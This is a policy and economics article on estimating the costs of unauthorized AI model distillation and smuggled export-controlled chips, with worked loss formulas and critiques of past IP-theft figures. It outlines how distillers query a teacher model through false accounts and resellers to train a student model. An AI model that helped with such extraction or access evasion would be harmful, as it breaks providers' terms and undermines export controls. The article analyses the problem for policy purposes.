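# The Economic Costs of Failing to Prevent AI Model Distillation or Enforce Chip Controls, and How to Estimate Them

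## How AI capabilities are copied and controlled chips diverted

Distillation means training one artificial intelligence (AI) model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Diversion means moving export-controlled chips, by smuggling or other means, to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have them. Leading AI developers forbid rivals to distill their models, and the US government forbids diversion. US officials and AI companies accuse Chinese firms of doing both on a large scale. Any estimate of what distillation and diversion cost the United States, or another country in its position, depends on how a developer earns money from a model, what the rules prohibit, and how strong the evidence is that anyone broke them.

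### What a frontier model costs and how it pays

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. US frontier developers spend billions of dollars training them on compute (the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models) and try to earn the money back through subscriptions and usage fees, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The usage fees come mostly from businesses that connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API).

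Much of this spending comes before the first sale, and the amount doesn't depend on how many customers the model attracts. The price of each answer therefore has to cover part of this spending as well as the chips and electricity used to produce the answer. A rival that reaches nearly the same quality without paying for the research can charge less, or give its model away as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

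This came to public attention in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model. Its reasoning seemed competitive with that of OpenAI's o1, at a reported training cost of about $6 million. That figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underneath R1. According to the report, it covers only the final training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments, so it isn't comparable to an American developer's total budget.

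### How distillation works

The process has four steps:

1. The distiller writes prompts, often thousands of variations on a single skill such as coding, and sends them to the stronger model (the "teacher").
2. It collects the answers, ideally with the reasoning that led to them. It may also ask the teacher to grade answers from its own model.
3. It trains the weaker model (the "student") on this material. In the original version of the technique the student learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible output. An outsider who sees only text trains on pairs of prompts and answers, or uses the teacher's grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and score.
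4. It releases the student, as a paid service or as open weights.

The teacher model's parameters stay on its developer's servers. The distiller gets a model that imitates some of the teacher's behavior, and how well it does so is a hard empirical question.

Much distillation is lawful and routine. Developers distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Makers of small open models also rely on distillation. American companies distill their rivals' models too. Elon Musk testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) quotes that remark as evidence that the practice is common.

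Distillation is unauthorized when it breaks the provider's terms or access limits. Some sources call this adversarial distillation or a distillation attack. Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so a Chinese lab that collects Claude's answers has usually broken an access limit before it trains anything. Anthropic says the labs it describes got access through false accounts and resellers. The definition applies regardless of nationality, so if xAI broke OpenAI's terms, its distillation was also unauthorized.

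Anthropic also argues that distillation lets foreign labs close the gap that chip controls are meant to preserve, and that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. Anthropic has an interest here, since it sells one of the models at issue and has consistently supported export controls. Still, the basic point seems right, because a student model needs hardware to train on and a lab short of hardware has more reason to copy another lab's results.

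### What the chip controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the chip controls. It greatly expanded them in October 2022, and exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to China. Whether a shipment needs a license depends on the type of chip, the destination, the buyer and the use. BIS brings civil cases against violators, and the Justice Department prosecutes willful ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026). BIS also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that face extra license requirements.

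Chip controls are meant to preserve the American lead in compute. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the US share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74 percent and China's at 14 percent.

A Chinese company can get an American chip lawfully, by buying it under a BIS license, or through diversion, without a license. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a diversion case, Operation Gatekeeper, against a network that had allegedly shipped or tried to ship at least $160 million worth of chips to mainland China and Hong Kong while declaring other customers.

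A Chinese company can also use controlled chips remotely, renting time on hardware in, say, Malaysia that never enters China. BIS concluded in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network fell outside the export regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. Until November 2026, US controls therefore did not generally stop a foreign data center from renting controlled chips to Chinese customers, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

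Counting every banned chip that a Chinese developer trained on as smuggled will overstate diversion. In February 2026, a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation that the United States does not let China buy. But the export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens, quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), thinks that Chinese labs may have trained on Blackwell chips in data centers outside China. Of these two routes, only smuggling was clearly illegal at the time.

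### The rules as of December 2026

Two rules that BIS issued in 2026 account for most of the current position. The January rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), opened a legal route for Nvidia's H200, a chip from the Hopper generation that preceded Blackwell. BIS had reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a "presumption of denial", which meant that it would normally refuse. It now decides case by case, provided that the chip scores below 21,000 on total processing performance (TPP), a measure that combines a chip's operations per second with the bit length of the numbers it handles, and that its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The conditions are strict:

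- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers.
- The exports may not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- An independent US laboratory has to test the chips in the United States before export.
- The buyer must screen remote users and keep out unauthorized ones.

A separate presidential proclamation put a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they enter the United States on their way to China. The presumption of denial still applies to more powerful chips and to Chinese companies' sites in third countries.

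The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Part of the reason was that Beijing licensed imports case by case and let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent, only in August, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave analysts a forecast that included no such sales. The US still permits the exports, but Nvidia has stopped shipping for now, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

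The second rule, which covers remote use, took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an "interim final" rule, so it applies immediately while BIS accepts public comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the main changes and does not list a withdrawal of January's H200 policy among them.

Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to any data center, anywhere in the world, that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP at one site or across linked sites combined. That equals about 760 Nvidia H100s, at a little under 16,000 TPP each, which is small by the standards of frontier training. Data centers that already serve such customers above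 the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, but it excludes qualifying US-owned buyers. It formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS had declined to enforce since May 2025.

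The government's view of earlier rentals is less clear. Morrison Foerster's lawyers call the rule's statements about past remote-access deployments "significant but contestable", which suggests there will be a dispute over whether some of those deployments were lawful.

The rule could slow Chinese model releases. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry has threatened to respond.

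A company on the Entity List can still set up a new subsidiary and buy through it. The Affiliates Rule would close this gap by automatically applying Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties. BIS suspended the rule as part of a trade truce with China and has extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026).

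### The accusations of 2026

Suspicion of DeepSeek goes back to 2024, but three American developers disclosed much more in February 2026. In a letter quoted by Defense One (2026), OpenAI told the House select committee on China that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models". Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extracting more than 16 million exchanges from Claude, and said it had traced each campaign to the lab responsible with high confidence. Google's threat intelligence group reported similar attempts on its Gemini models.

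The White House followed on April 23 with a memorandum, NSTM-4, from Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, but he named no company. He promised to share intelligence with US developers, work with them on defenses and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. He also conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted by Asia Times, although their makers can present them as comparable at a fraction of the cost. That gap in performance bears on any estimate of losses.

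In September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026): DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies judged that the six had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" and called distillation the core of their development strategy. They also said DeepSeek's low figure for its training costs was misleading because it omitted the true cost of data taken from American models.

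The advisory is the strongest official statement so far, but parts of it deserve caution. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek's later versions of R1 and V3 may explain some of the discrepancy, but the agencies date the copying to "between late 2024 and mid-2025", before GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released. The agencies also infer that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Heavy traffic shows that a company wanted the data, but not how much the data improved its models.

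Penalties have lagged behind the accusations. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of offenders and authorize sanctions. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, BIS had put no company on the Entity List over distillation.

### Denials, and the state of the law

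Beijing and Chinese labs have dismissed the charges. They had some grounds for this in the spring. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which favors sanctions, concedes that the debate had until then rested on disclosures by the targeted companies. DeepSeek had already answered an earlier version of the accusation. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, the company's researchers told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model had been trained on web pages containing AI-written text. Such training would make a model somewhat similar to ChatGPT without deliberate copying, so similarity alone is weak evidence. DeepSeek's reply does not address Anthropic's later claims about traffic from false accounts.

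Whether distillation itself breaks US law is unsettled. Sokhansanj argues that it mostly does not amount to theft:

- Copyright fits badly, because distillation does not copy a model's code and a model's outputs have no human author.
- A distiller does not practice a patented method merely by training on answers.
- Trade secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret, and any customer can see ordinary answers.

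Sokhansanj's trade secret argument looks less secure than it did in July, when it was made. It rests partly on a lack of evidence that distillers had obtained full nonpublic reasoning chains, and Sokhansanj says such evidence would change the case. Anthropic had already said that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, and in September the agencies alleged that MiniMax had distilled step-by-step reasoning from American models. Neither source establishes that anyone obtained the complete hidden reasoning, so the question is open.

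The legal case against distillers is probably stronger if it rests on how they gained access. Breaking a website's terms of service does not normally violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, especially since the Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). But using false identities to regain access after a provider has cut it off might violate the Act. Even then, prosecutors would struggle to enforce an indictment against people in China, which is one reason Just Security prefers the Entity List. To list a company, the government needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests.

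Critics also accuse the American developers of hypocrisy, since they trained their own models on text scraped from the internet, often without permission. Just Security calls this an obvious counterargument that any serious treatment must address. Sokhansanj goes further, arguing that the developers drew on open-source software, published research and their users' data, and now want to stop others from learning from the results. Scraping differs from distillation in method, since reading a public web page does not take thousands of false accounts. That difference supports the developers' complaint about access, but it gives much less support to the broader claim that a model's answers belong to the company that trained it, and much of the talk of "theft" depends on that claim.

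## Deciding what counts as a loss, to whom, and compared with what

A loss is the difference between what happened and what would otherwise have happened. Two analysts who agree on every fact about distillation and smuggling can still publish very different figures if they compare those facts with different alternatives or count different people's gains. It's best to make both choices before collecting data.

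### The baseline

The baseline is the situation against which an analyst measures the loss. Take an imaginary country that loses $100 million a year to copying and diversion under its present level of enforcement. The reported loss depends on the baseline:

- Under perfect enforcement nobody breaks the rules and the country loses nothing. Measured against that, the loss is $100 million.
- Feasible enforcement is the best the country could have done with the legal powers, technology and money reasonably available to it. Some violators would still get through. If they would cost the country $55 million, the loss from weak enforcement is $45 million.
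- With no rule at all, rivals would buy the chips openly and train on the country's models as they liked. If that would cost $130 million, the country is $30 million better off with its badly enforced rule than with none.

Only the $45 million is the cost of failing to enforce. The $100 million includes $55 million that the country could not have prevented at reasonable cost, and the $30 million measures what the rule already achieves. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) gives the basic reason for rejecting a baseline of perfect enforcement, which is that enforcement is costly, so a society aims for the degree of compliance it thinks it can afford.

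Researchers who study the cost of drug use have faced the same choice. In a Belgian study summarized by BELSPO, the country's science policy office, researchers compared conditions in 2012 with a hypothetical world in which nobody had ever misused alcohol, tobacco or drugs. That comparison measures the whole problem, but no policy could have created that world. Collins and colleagues' *International guidelines for the estimation of the avoidable costs of substance abuse* (2006), published by Health Canada, addresses the narrower question of how much of the cost could be avoided. Likewise, the avoidable loss here is the part that feasible enforcement would have prevented.

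Perfect enforcement looks especially unrealistic for distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes businesses that resell access to American models and expect to lose accounts, including one that lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses. Distillers can also run open-source routing software themselves, and blocking one copy doesn't stop anyone from starting another.

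### Having a control and enforcing it

Comparing the rule with no rule at all adds a cost that has little to do with enforcement. When the United States bans sales of a chip to China, Nvidia loses the profit it would lawfully have made there. It would lose that profit even if nobody smuggled chips and BIS employed no investigators, so the loss is a cost of having the control. If this cost were $20 million in the imaginary country, the rule would be worth $10 million rather than $30 million, before subtracting what the country already spends on enforcement.

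The cost of enforcing a control consists of investigations, prosecutions, customer checks and delays to honest buyers. Stigler argues that the total should include the expenses of innocent parties and the compliance costs of regulated companies. An agency has little reason to count these costs, since they don't come out of its budget.

An analyst can tell the two kinds of cost apart by holding the rule fixed, imagining that enforcement effort doubles, and seeing which items change. Most of Nvidia's lost Chinese revenue would stay the same, so while that loss may be a good argument against the control, it is a poor one against hiring more investigators. Supporters of controls can make the reverse mistake of crediting extra investigators with the value of the entire American lead in compute.

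Nvidia earns revenue from chips that are later smuggled, so stopping the smuggling can reduce its sales. The estimate should include this loss because it varies with enforcement. The loss will be small when demand exceeds supply, since Nvidia can sell the chips to other customers.

The baseline also needs a date, because the rules changed. Before the remote-access rule took effect in November 2026, any U.S. loss from Chinese companies renting controlled chips abroad arose mostly because the rules were narrow. An unlicensed deployment that the new rule covers is a violation, so the resulting loss can count as a cost of failing to enforce the controls.

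### Whose gains and losses count

A company counts its own profit, while a country counts the gains and losses of its residents. An alliance adds the residents of its other members, and a world estimate covers everyone, including the rival.

One lost sale shows how much the definition of a loss matters. Suppose an American business pays an American developer $100 a month to use a model, and serving that customer costs the developer $40 in chips and electricity. The business then switches to a Chinese rival that has distilled the model and offers an equally good one for $30 a month, which costs the rival $25 to provide.

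The developer loses $60, not $100, because it no longer spends $40 serving the customer. The business saves $70 and the rival earns $5. The United States gains $10 on this sale, and the world gains $15 because the cost of serving the customer falls from $40 to $25. Nearly all of the developer's loss is a transfer, meaning a loss to one party that is an equal gain to another.

The result changes if the customer lives elsewhere. Here Germany stands for an ally and India for a country outside the alliance:

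| Standpoint | American buyer | German buyer | Indian buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| American developer | −$60 | −$60 | −$60 |
| United States | +$10 | −$60 | −$60 |
| United States and allies | +$10 | +$10 | −$60 |
| World | +$15 | +$15 | +$15 |

A US estimate therefore depends heavily on how many of the lost customers live abroad. It also depends on the quality of the rival's model. The White House concedes that distilled models fall short of the originals. If the rival's model is worth $20 a month less to the American buyer, the buyer gains only $50, the United States loses $10 and the world loses $5. The buyer still switches because the saving on price is more than the $20 lost in quality.

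Some of the rival's customers would never have paid $100. They gain from the cheap model, but the developer loses no sales to them, so an analyst who counts them as lost customers will overstate the damage. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) warned in 2010 that assumptions about how many buyers would otherwise have bought the original can have "enormous impacts" on estimates of losses to counterfeiting. *Federal Researchers Point to Problems With Piracy Numbers*, a summary of GAO's findings by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, adds that such estimates leave out the money buyers save and then spend elsewhere.

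Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, the essay that founded the economics of law enforcement, defines the net damage from an offense as the harm to others minus the gain to the offender. Stigler doubts that society places any positive value on gains it has already declared illicit. This dispute hardly matters for a national estimate, which excludes the offender's $5 because the offender is abroad. The $70 goes to an American customer who has broken no rule, so Stigler's objection doesn't apply to it.

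Becker also warns against dismissing theft as a pure transfer. Thieves use time and equipment to steal, and if they compete with one another, the value of those resources will roughly equal the value of what they take. This fits chip smuggling fairly well, since much of the markup on a diverted chip may cover shell companies, middlemen and the risk of prison. It fits distillation badly, because the developer still has its model after a rival copies from it, so nothing ties the rival's spending on fake accounts to the developer's losses. Foreigners also bear most of that spending, so it counts only in an estimate of losses to the world as a whole.

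American companies' interests also differ. CNAS points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Chinese open-weight models on their cloud platforms, including models from the companies accused of distillation. A customer who leaves Claude for one of those models may still be paying an American cloud company, and that company's profit offsets part of Anthropic's loss.

Analysis of US policy usually takes a national standpoint. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) publishes Circular A-4, its guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. The 2003 version directs agencies to focus on US citizens and residents and to report effects abroad separately. A November 2023 revision took a global view in some cases and let agencies count effects on US strategic interests, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*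 (2023). OMB withdrew that revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, according to a later article also titled *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Losses to allies are still worth reporting separately, because chip controls depend on allied governments' cooperation.

### The formula

Let *e* be the level of enforcement, with *e* = 0 standing for what the country does today. L(*e*) is the annual loss that remains at level *e*, and C(*e*) is the extra annual cost of enforcing at that level. Then:

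Net benefit of enforcement = L(0) − L(*e*) − C(*e*)

For distillation, *e* includes the developers' own defenses as well as government action, and C(*e*) includes what the developers spend on them. The imaginary country might face these figures, in millions of dollars a year:

| Extra cost, C(*e*) | Remaining loss, L(*e*) | Loss prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 70 | 30 | 20 |
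| 20 | 55 | 45 | 25 |
| 30 | 48 | 52 | 22 |
| 40 | 45 | 55 | 15 |

The country should spend $20 million, because the next $10 million would prevent only $7 million of loss. If effort can vary smoothly, it should rise until the last dollar spent prevents exactly one dollar of loss, or −L′(*e*) = C′(*e*). The analyst also uses this rule to decide what "feasible" means, so tolerating the $55 million of the original loss that remains at the best level of spending is not a failure.

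Stigler states the rule slightly differently, which matters for an agency with a fixed budget. The last dollar spent on enforcement should return as much as it would elsewhere. If BIS could prevent $2 of harm per dollar by policing some other export, it should stop at $10 million here, because the second $10 million prevents only $1.50 of harm per dollar.

C(*e*) need not rise in proportion to effort. Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, separate fixed enforcement costs from those that rise with the number of offenders. A system for tracing chips costs about the same whether ten firms are smuggling or a hundred, but each prosecution costs extra. If tougher enforcement deters smugglers, the government has fewer to prosecute, and the savings offset part of the added cost.

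L(*e*) is harder to estimate, and agency records are of limited help. Stigler cites the Federal Trade Commission, which in fiscal 1966 spent $1,272,000 plus overhead to inspect 12,625 plants and settle 213 cases on fur and textile labels. Those figures measure the commission's activity but not how much mislabeling it prevented. Counts of seized chips or banned accounts have the same weakness.

From a national standpoint the loss has four parts:

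L = P − U + I + S

P is the profit that residents lose, minus any profit that other residents make. It excludes the share belonging to foreign shareholders. U is the gain to resident users from cheaper or more widely available models. I is the value of future innovation that doesn't happen, and S is the cost to national security and public safety.

With an American buyer and a model of equal quality, P is $60 and U is $70, so the country gains $10 from the copying before any effect on future research is counted. An analysis that left out that effect would nearly always favor copying, since a copy is cheap once somebody has paid for the original. The lost $60 would have helped to pay for the next model. Suppose the developer responds by cutting $20 of research that would have been worth $40 to Americans. The country saves $20 and forgoes $40, so I is $20, and L is 60 − 70 + 20 = $10, a net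 loss. Some of that $40 would have been the developer's own future profit. If it is included in I, including it in P as well would count it twice.

Whether I is that large is an empirical question, because a developer that expects copying might cut its research or might work faster to stay ahead. If U exceeds the other three parts combined, L is negative and stopping the violation would make the country poorer.

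The first effect of diverted chips on P, by contrast, is often favorable, because an American company has made a sale. The harm comes later, when the buyer uses the chips to train or run models that compete with American ones or serve the Chinese military. Most of the case for enforcing chip controls therefore rests on I and S, which are the hardest parts to measure.

S also raises a problem of principle. *How Geopolitics is Changing the Economics of Innovation* (Chatterji and Murray, 2025) observes that economic policy aims to raise living standards, while security policy aims to keep people physically safe. These aims can conflict, and in their view economists have hardly begun to work out how to trade one against the other. It is probably best to report S on its own line, so that a reader who rejects its dollar value can still use the rest.

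### Time horizon and discounting

The four parts occur at different times. Lost profit starts as soon as customers leave, while lost innovation may take years to show. Security losses could come even later or not at all. To add them up, an analyst converts each loss to its present value by dividing it by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the annual discount rate and *t* is the number of years until the loss occurs.

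The 2003 Circular A-4 calls for results at two discount rates, 3 and 7 percent a year after inflation. A loss of $100 million ten years away is worth $74 million today at 3 percent and $51 million at 7 percent. If the loss is twenty years away, it is worth $55 million and $26 million. The withdrawn 2023 revision used 2 percent, which would give $67 million at twenty years. A high rate therefore weakens the case for preventing distant harms, and a company that discounts at 10 percent or more will place less weight on them than its government does.

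OMB also publishes rates based on Treasury borrowing costs, and these rates are easy to use by mistake. OMB intends them for lease-or-buy decisions and cost-effectiveness studies. The ten-year rate of 3.7 percent in OMB (2026) is nominal, meaning it includes inflation, but a cost-benefit estimate in constant dollars needs a rate that excludes inflation.

Analysts who doubt that a loss will happen should reflect that doubt in the probability they assign to it, not in a higher discount rate. A higher rate reduces the present value of all distant losses, whether they are likely or not.

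How long a loss lasts usually matters more than its monthly size. Distillation may only bring forward a model that the rival would have built anyway. If it saves the rival six months, and competition from the rival's model costs American developers $10 million a month, the lost profit is about $60 million. Projecting the same monthly loss over ten years would give $1.2 billion before discounting, which is twenty times too much. Six months is too short a horizon, however, if the early gain compounds, for instance because customers stay with the first cheap model they adopt. CNAS worries about a stronger form of compounding, in which a rival uses its improved models to speed up its own AI research. Since nobody can yet rule that out, an estimate should give results for both a short horizon and a long one.

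### Why distillation and diverted chips need a joint estimate

Distillation and diverted chips each affect how much the other is worth to the rival, so estimating their costs separately and adding them will usually give the wrong total.

Distillation can partly substitute for advanced chips. A lab that collects training data from Claude uses Anthropic's computers to generate it, which, as CNAS notes, spares the lab's own limited compute for other work. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, likewise describes distillation as a partial way around the chip controls. But distillation and chips are also complements because, as Anthropic argues, large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips.

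Two extreme cases show why this matters. In one, the rival needs both distilled data and diverted chips to catch up, and either is of little use alone. In the other, either will do. The losses, in millions of dollars a year, might be:

| What the rival can get | Loss if it needs both | Loss if either will do |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled data and diverted chips | 100 | 100 |
| Distilled data only | 20 | 80 |
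| Diverted chips only | 20 | 80 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If the rival needs both distillation and diverted chips, stopping either one alone saves $80 million. Those two savings add up to $160 million, but stopping both saves only $100 million, the entire loss. If the rival needs only one of them, stopping either alone saves just $20 million, because the rival falls back on the other. Those savings add up to $40 million, but stopping both saves $100 million.

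Separate estimates can therefore lead a government to fund too much enforcement or too little. Suppose each enforcement program costs $30 million. If the rival needs both inputs, each program appears worth funding when assessed alone, but once one is running, adding the other saves only $20 million, which is less than it costs. If the rival can make do with either input, neither program appears worth funding alone, even though the two together would save $100 million and cost $60 million.

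Real rivals fall between these extremes, probably at different points. A lab with very few chips can't make much use of millions of collected answers, so it is closer to needing both. For a lab with enough compute to train a model but not enough to also generate good data, more chips and more distilled data are closer to substitutes. The value of distilled data is also disputed. IAPS cautions that a teacher's answers don't always improve the student and may not help with reinforcement learning, whereas CNAS lists grading the student's attempts during reinforcement learning as one of the main uses of distillation.

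Analysts should estimate all four rows of the table rather than two separate totals. If an official insists on one figure for each channel, the analyst can average the savings from stopping that channel first and from stopping it second. This gives $50 million per channel in both cases, which sums to the correct total but hides the difference that should decide which programs to fund.

The same problem arises within distillation. CNAS notes that once one Chinese lab has trained on an American model's answers and released an open-weight model, other Chinese labs can distill from that model freely. Blocking one of several distillers may therefore prevent very little of the loss, and adding up a separate loss for each company would count much of the damage more than once.

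## What earlier estimates of technology theft show

Published estimates of what technology theft costs the United States range from about $2 billion to $600 billion a year, mostly because analysts used different methods. They have compared theft with other crimes, added up existing figures, surveyed companies, counted what victims spent on research, and tracked share prices. None of these methods gives the loss L from the formula above, though some give usable parts of it. The most careful study of stolen technology instead uses econometrics to measure what the thief gained.

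### Proxy ratios

A proxy ratio assumes that theft is about as large as something already measured. The best-known example comes from the Center for Responsible Enterprise and Trade (CREATe), a nonprofit that helps companies protect their intellectual property (IP), and the consulting firm PwC. They estimated that trade secret theft costs the United States and other advanced economies 1 to 3 percent of GDP, a result that Passman (2014), in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft*, presented to a Senate subcommittee as CREATe's chief executive.

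CREATe and PwC had no usable national data on stolen secrets, so they collected eight other figures:

| Proxy | Share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Fraud by employees, worldwide | 5% |
| Illicit money flows out of developing countries | 3.7% (of those countries' GDP) |
| US tax evasion | 3.25% |
| Corruption, worldwide | 2.9% |
| US research and development | 2.7% |
| Black markets, worldwide | 2.5% |
| Illegal drug use in the US | 1.4% |
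| Software piracy, worldwide | 0.1% |

Only four of these eight figures fall between 1 and 3 percent, although they wrote that most do. One of the four is research spending, which is not a crime. The others have little in common with the theft of secrets. The drug figure includes medical treatment and lost work, and unpaid tax is mostly a transfer from the government to the people who evade it.

More seriously, a proxy ratio can't show how much loss enforcement prevents. If trade secret theft doubled or stopped tomorrow, all eight proxies would stay about the same, and so would the estimate.

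Ciuriak and Ptashkina (2021), in *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*, used a different proxy and got a much smaller estimate. They took the share of inventory that US retailers lose to shoplifting, dishonest employees and similar causes, about 1.62 percent, and applied it to the $128.7 billion that foreigners paid to use American IP in 2019. This gives about $2.1 billion a year, or 0.01 percent of GDP. One percent of that year's GDP would be $214 billion, roughly a hundred times as much. The smaller estimate covers only theft across borders, but that can hardly explain a gap of this size.

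The retail comparison is better justified, because shopkeepers and owners of secrets both spend more on protection when they have more to lose. But companies don't license their most valuable secrets, so licensing payments may be much too small a base for the estimate. Ciuriak and Ptashkina also point out that US courts award only about $100 million a year in trade secret cases, which would be less than 0.1% of a $180 billion loss. They find it hard to believe that companies that guard their secrets carefully would recover so little. The low awards are weaker evidence than they look, though, because many victims never learn of a theft and a thief in another country is hard to sue.

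### Compilations, and where the $600 billion came from

The Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property (the IP Commission) is a private bipartisan group led by a former director of national intelligence and a former ambassador to China. IP Commission (2013) put the annual loss at over $300 billion. The commissioners reviewed existing studies and judged the total probably comparable to US exports to Asia. They called the exact figure "unknowable" and conceded that some of the surveys they relied on were flawed.

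IP Commission (2017) replaced this judgment with a sum, in billions of dollars a year:

| Component | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit goods | 29 | 41 | 20% of the estimated value of the fakes |
| Pirated software | 18 | 18 | 0.1% of US GDP |
| Stolen trade secrets | 180 | 540 | CREATe and PwC's 1–3% of GDP |
| Total | 227 | 599 | |

The Commission published these totals as more than $225 billion and as much as $600 billion. It gave no separate high figure for software, but using $18 billion produces the upper total.

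Trade secrets make up 79 percent of the low total and 90 percent of the high one, so most of the compilation's estimate comes from the CREATe and PwC ratio. The smaller items are also unreliable. The Commission assumed that a fifth of counterfeits displace a genuine sale, though it called the true share unknowable. It also seems to have counted some goods twice, because its worldwide total for fake American products includes those sold in the United States.

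The uncertainty disappeared from the $600 billion figure in stages:

1. In 2014, CREATe and PwC offered 1 to 3 percent as a reasonable estimate by analogy, and warned that accurate measurement was difficult.
2. In February 2017, the Commission multiplied that range by an $18 trillion GDP and reported a total that "could be as high as $600 billion". It announced the result in a press release titled *Up to $600 Billion Dollars in American Intellectual Property Stolen Annually* (2017). The lower figure appeared in the text but not in the headline.
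3. A year later, in comments on proposed tariffs, IP Commission (2018) wrote that the loss "likely reaches $600 billion annually". The top of the range had become the likely value.
4. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), in *Technology Protection*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, put the cost at $300 billion to $600 billion a year and attributed all of it to China. It added that this captured only the immediate losses.

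NSCAI cited a 2020 *Guardian* article that quoted William Evanina, then the government's head of counterintelligence. The two ends of the range match the IP Commission's 2013 and 2017 figures, although the citation doesn't establish where Evanina got them. If they came from the Commission, the $225 billion lower bound was dropped, and a total for theft by anyone, including American employees, was mistaken for a total for China. In 2013 the Commission had put China's share of international IP theft at between 50 and 80 percent.

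The two sources have also supported each other. In 2017 the Commission cited Evanina's earlier estimate of $400 billion a year in losses from hacking as consistent with its own range. An analyst who treats them as independent may be counting the same guess twice.

A UK government review of research on trade secrets repeats the CREATe and PwC ratio on its own, although it labels the figure an industry estimate.

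The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) also gives a figure of $600 billion in *How Much Have the Chinese Actually Taken?*, but as a possible cumulative total over more than two decades. Its annual figure for Chinese cyber espionage is $20 billion to $30 billion, excluding spying by human agents. CSIS also notes that some stolen IP can't be turned into products, which the larger estimates don't account for.

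A compilation is useful as a list of studies to check. Its total can be no more reliable than its largest component, so an analyst should find that component first and examine how it was calculated. The same applies to any official figure for losses to distillation.

### Company surveys

The direct way to estimate losses from technology theft is to ask the victims. For *China* (2011), the US International Trade Commission (USITC) sent a questionnaire to 5,051 American companies in industries that depend heavily on IP. It then extrapolated from the replies to all such industries, which made up about 16 percent of the US economy.

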